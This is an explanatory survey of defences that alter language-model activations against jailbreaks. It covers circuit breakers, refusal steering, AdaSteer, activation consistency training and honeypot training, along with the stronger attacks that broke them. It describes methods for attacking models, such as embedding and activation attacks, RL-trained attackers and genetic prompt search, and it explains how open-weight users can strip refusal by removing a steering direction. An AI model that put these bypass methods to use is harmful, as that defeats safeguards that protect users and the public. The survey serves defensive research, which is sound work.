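Developers can train a language model to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. The training can take only minutes and needs no jailbreaks in its data. The resulting models resist many attacks, but stronger attacks have since broken several of these defences, though some need access that a chatbot's users don't have. Most of the methods still fine-tune the model on chosen examples, so they are less direct than they appear.

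### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training. They argue that the internal states behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it, so a developer can disrupt those states without addressing the prompts.

The method uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, generated by a model without safeguards. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so for that model the researchers kept only the answers in the circuit breaker set, because including the requests might have triggered refusal instead of the states they wanted to disrupt. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set.

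Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h(x) the activations of the model in training. Each set has its own loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))), for x in the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖, for x in the retain set

The rerouting loss changes the activations on harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones. If the original activations were (3, 4), moving them to (4, 3) would give a cosine of 0.96, while moving them to (4, −3) would give a cosine of zero and end the penalty. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text where they were.

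At step t of T, the total loss is

α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

With α = 10, the value for Llama-3, the weight on disruption falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on preserving ordinary behaviour rises from 0 to 5. The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. A run of 150 steps took 20 minutes on one A100, compared with 128 chip-hours for R2D2.

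Under attack, a model with circuit breakers often starts a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. The table gives attack success rates before and after adding circuit breakers. The average covers ten tests, including some not shown.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
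| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it was trained against, slightly better than Mistral with circuit breakers did, but it was far more vulnerable to PAIR. The circuit breakers also reduced the models' ordinary abilities only slightly. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%, while R2D2 refused 10.6%.

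Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and training small classifiers, called probes, to stop the answer when they detected harmful activations. Across five tests on Llama-3, the better probe cut average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking activations throughout the answer. But the attackers didn't know about the probe, so its result is probably optimistic.

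### Stronger attacks

An attack with no limit on how far it can move the embeddings should almost always succeed, so the 9.6% and 15.7% success rates in the table suggested that the test was too weak. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the test with a better optimiser and starting point. Success rose to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. When they also generated 20 responses per request during the attack and counted it as successful if any response was harmful, the success rate reached 100% on both models.

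They point out that the same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers. The result doesn't favour adversarial training either, since unlimited embedding attacks also broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. This attacker is unrealistically strong for a closed model, because users can't supply their own embeddings, but anyone can do so with an open-weight model. The result refutes the original claim about embedding attacks but doesn't show how well circuit breakers resist text attacks.

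Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on text in *Training with Honeypots*. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model, with up to 15 minutes per request. Several judge models then assessed the responses, and the table shows how often each judge counted an attack as successful.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Qwen-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
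|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.9% | 38.1% | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| WildGuard | 98.5% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| Actionability judge | 66.3% | 12.7% | 60.0% | 44.4% |
| Mean of four judges | 84.9% | 47.4% | 77.3% | 72.8% |

On Llama-3, circuit breakers look worthless when scored by WildGuard but very effective when scored by the actionability judge. WildGuard may be counting garbled answers as harmful because they aren't refusals. The actionability judge measures whether an answer contains instructions that someone could use, which is closer to what matters. Even by that measure, circuit breakers helped Qwen-3 only modestly.

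Nasr and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, along with eleven other defences, and broke all twelve. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model rewrites the prompts, and human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and did not artificially limit computation.

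The contrast with fixed attacks was greatest for defences that only add text to the prompt. Two of these try to keep an agent on the user's task, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People found 265 working attacks against one and 178 against the other. A third defence optimises a protective prompt against jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

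Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and they say their figures shouldn't be used to rank defences. Their results mean that circuit breakers can't be treated as secure, but a developer might still use them to make attacks slower or less useful, as the actionability scores for Llama-3 suggest.

### Can a developer locate harm inside a model?

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) question the assumption behind these methods, that an intervention can be faithful, meaning that it removes harmful concepts from the activations and leaves everything else intact. This is possible when the concept lies along straight directions. They offer a theorem that it is impossible in general, because the least distorting way to remove every trace of a concept is to replace the activations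 with a constant, which destroys all useful information.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the activations are two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, which are equally common. The second is 1 for questions and −1 for commands, which are also equally common and unrelated to harm. Replacing the first number with 0.5 removes all information about harm and keeps the second number, with an average squared change of 0.25. Replacing both numbers with their averages gives an average squared change of 1.25, although under the theorem this change should be the smaller of the two.

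The experiments by Yang and colleagues support a weaker claim. Two existing methods that adjust activations often failed against jailbreaks unlike their training data. A plot of one model's activations also showed a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so a simple linear change can't separate the two cleanly in that model. Yang and colleagues also note that circuit breakers succeed partly by making the model produce nonsense, which suggests the method disrupts much more than a concept of harm.

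A chatbot needs information about harm to decide what to refuse, so removing all of it would be a strange goal. Their remedy makes that information more explicit by fine-tuning the model to name any unsafe concepts in a request before it answers, which should gather those concepts into simpler directions.

### Steering towards refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

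A defence can add such a vector v to the activations h whenever the model runs:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. If a layer computes Wx + b, adding λv to its output is the same as replacing b with b + λv. Steering at a fixed strength is therefore a weight edit that needs no gradient descent. But the edit shifts the layer's output towards refusal by the same amount on every prompt, so a shift large enough to stop a difficult jailbreak will also make the model refuse some harmless requests.

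Choosing a different refusal direction doesn't seem to solve this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Other studies, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that control refusal, and a separate direction for harmfulness. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

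AdaSteer uses harmfulness as a second signal. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, compute the refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. They compute the harmfulness direction from harmless and harmful requests that it answered. The activations then change by

h′ = h + λ_r v_R + λ_c v_H

The first term pushes towards refusal, and λ_r grows as a prompt's activations lie further from the refusals. For example, if λ_r = 0.2 − 0.1p, a prompt at position p = −1 gets a push of 0.3 and one at p = −4 gets a push of 0.6. The second term pushes back towards answering, and λ_c grows as the prompt looks more harmless.

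This method cut the average success rate of seven fixed attacks from 58.6% to 8.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.7% to 14.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Qwen answered 91.1% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 95.0%, while Gemma answered 92.8%, up from 86.3%. The method changes no weights, but its developers used a small set of jailbreaks to adjust the strengths.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, broke AdaSteer with an attack that alters the model's activations. Across three models and three judges, average harmfulness scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. AdaSteer helped a little on Gemma, where the three judges' scores were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.73 with it and 0.65, 0.64 and 0.83 without it. They argue that a steering defence amounts to a small adapter attached to the model, and so can hardly withstand this kind of attack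 any better than fine-tuning does.

Fine-tuned models also did badly. Llama-3 with circuit breakers scored between 0.70 and 0.91, and a version with latent adversarial training scored between 0.71 and 0.98. An attacker who can rewrite a model's activations is therefore a problem for the loop too. The attacker has to run the model to do this, so the threat again applies mainly to models with open weights. These results don't show how AdaSteer would fare against text prompts written specifically to beat it.

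Editing other weights requires knowing which ones to change. Researchers have tried to find where language models store particular facts, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these locations don't reliably predict which edits will work. Edits against jailbreaks could well have the same problem.

### Matching the activations of a plain request

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model to process a jailbreak like the plain request behind it, which it would usually refuse. Each training example pairs a plain request p with a jailbreak version p̃. The loss is

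Σ ‖h(p̃) − h₀(p)‖²

Here h₀ again denotes the frozen original model, and the sum runs over every layer and over the tokens that end both prompts. These are usually about six formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, so training acts just before the model begins to reason. A similar loss on harmless prompts helps preserve ordinary behaviour.

Shah and colleagues compared this with a simpler output-level method, which trains the model to answer the jailbreak as the original model answered the plain request. Both methods used the same pairs, about 100 per model. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each finished model and gave it 40 attempts at each of 100 requests. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

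| Model | Attack success, no defence | Activation-level | Output-level | MMLU, no defence | Activation-level | Output-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

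Matching activations gave more protection than the output-level method on four of the five models, but it lowered MMLU accuracy more on all five. On GPT-OSS-20B, the two methods were equally robust, so the output-level method was the better choice. An earlier study of models that don't reason before answering found the two methods about equal, with the output-level one slightly ahead.

Reasoning may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's private reasoning with reasoning from the original model that favoured answering. The models with matched activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs followed the reasoning and answered. Training on outputs had apparently taught them to refuse only after cautious reasoning.

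These are among the best results for any method of this kind under an attacker trained against the defence. But the attacker started from examples in the style of PAIR, and the training pairs also came from PAIR. An attacker that starts from the kind of jailbreak used in training may be less likely to find a different kind. The researchers also warn that attacks with access to the model's gradients might still succeed.

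The method was much weaker against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, activation matching reduced the success rate of one set of fixed injections from 64.8% to 0.7%, but an attacker trained against the defended model, with eight attempts per task, succeeded on 59.3% of tasks. The attacker's success rate was 37.0% on GPT-OSS-20B and 96.3% on Gemma-4-E4B.

Shah and colleagues found that what Qwen3-8B learned from the training was mostly close to a steering vector. They computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between the trained and original models. Adding it to the original model made that model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model removed most of the protection. At the highest strength, the vector also made the original model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. A developer might be able to get much of the benefit by steering alone, but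 anyone with the weights could also undo the defence.

### Training a model to fail uselessly

Simko and colleagues aim to limit the damage when a defence fails. They borrow the idea of a honeypot, a decoy that security teams set up to attract attackers. Their honeypots are answers that look harmful to automated judges but contain no usable instructions. In their training data, the judges together marked 90.6% of honeypots and 93.3% of truly harmful answers as harmful. People rated how usable the answers were from 0 to 4, giving honeypots 1.50 and harmful answers 3.38.

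Training makes both kinds of answer unlikely, but makes the truly harmful one less likely than the honeypot. Let s be the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer. The preference loss is

−log σ(β(s_honeypot − s_harmful − m))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how sharp the preference is, and m is the required gap between the two scores. With β = 2 and m = 0.5, scores of −3 for the honeypot and −2 for the harmful answer give a loss of 3.05. Swapping the scores reduces the loss to 0.31.

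The researchers added this loss to circuit breakers and to a simpler threshold defence, which only penalises harmful answers to which the model assigns too high a probability. The table gives attack success under the reinforcement-learning attacker, averaged over the four judges.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | With honeypots | Qwen-3-8B | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 78.6% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
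| Circuit breakers | 47.4% | 54.6% | 72.8% | 55.1% |

Honeypots helped in three of the four cases. They also made the remaining failures less useful. On Qwen-3, human ratings of the responses' usability fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with the threshold defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breakers. Many honeypots make little sense, so a person can often recognise one and try again. Honeypots therefore help most against automated attacks that rely on inexpensive judges.

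The researchers did not attack the model during training. The harmful answers come from the circuit breaker data, and a model without safeguards wrote the honeypots in advance. The researchers used attacks to choose the settings. They trained several versions, ran embedding attacks on them and kept the version that resisted best. This resembles one round of the loop, except that they did not retrain the model on the attacks that worked. Choosing the settings this way also explains the bad result for Llama-3 with circuit breakers, because the version that best resisted embedding attacks had the strongest preference setting, which worked poorly against text attacks.

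### How direct are these methods?

Only steering changes a model without training it. The other methods run gradient descent on examples that someone has selected, like any fine-tuning. They also differ in how they use attacks:

| Method | What changes | Use of attacks during development |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Weights, to alter activations | Fixed attacks help choose the settings |
| AdaSteer | Activations, while the model runs | A small set of jailbreaks adjusts the strengths |
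| Activation consistency training | Weights, to alter activations | Jailbreaks collected once form half of each training pair |
| Honeypots with the threshold defence | Weights, to alter output probabilities | Embedding attacks choose the settings |

Activation consistency training is closest to the loop. It attacks the original model once and trains on the successful attacks, but doesn't attack the retrained model to collect more. Honeypots with the threshold defence are furthest from editing representations, because no term in the loss involves activations.

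Training on activations seems to help in some cases. Against Simko and colleagues' text attacker, circuit breakers did far better than the threshold defence on Llama-3 but about the same on Qwen-3. Shah and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because both methods used the same pairs, and in it training on activations did better on four of the five models.

Developers need examples of harms to train circuit breakers, but they don't have to anticipate attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained versions on one category of harm at a time, each version protected strongly against that category, and its protection against other categories depended on how similar the harms were. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

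A list of harms is also a poor fit for prompt injection. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers for content that a model should never produce, and their tests on agents used inherently harmful requests, such as writing a fraudulent email. An injection can ask for an action that is acceptable when the user wants it, such as deleting a file. The activations behind that action may look the same whether the request comes from the user or an injection, in which case disrupting them would also stop the agent from doing its job.
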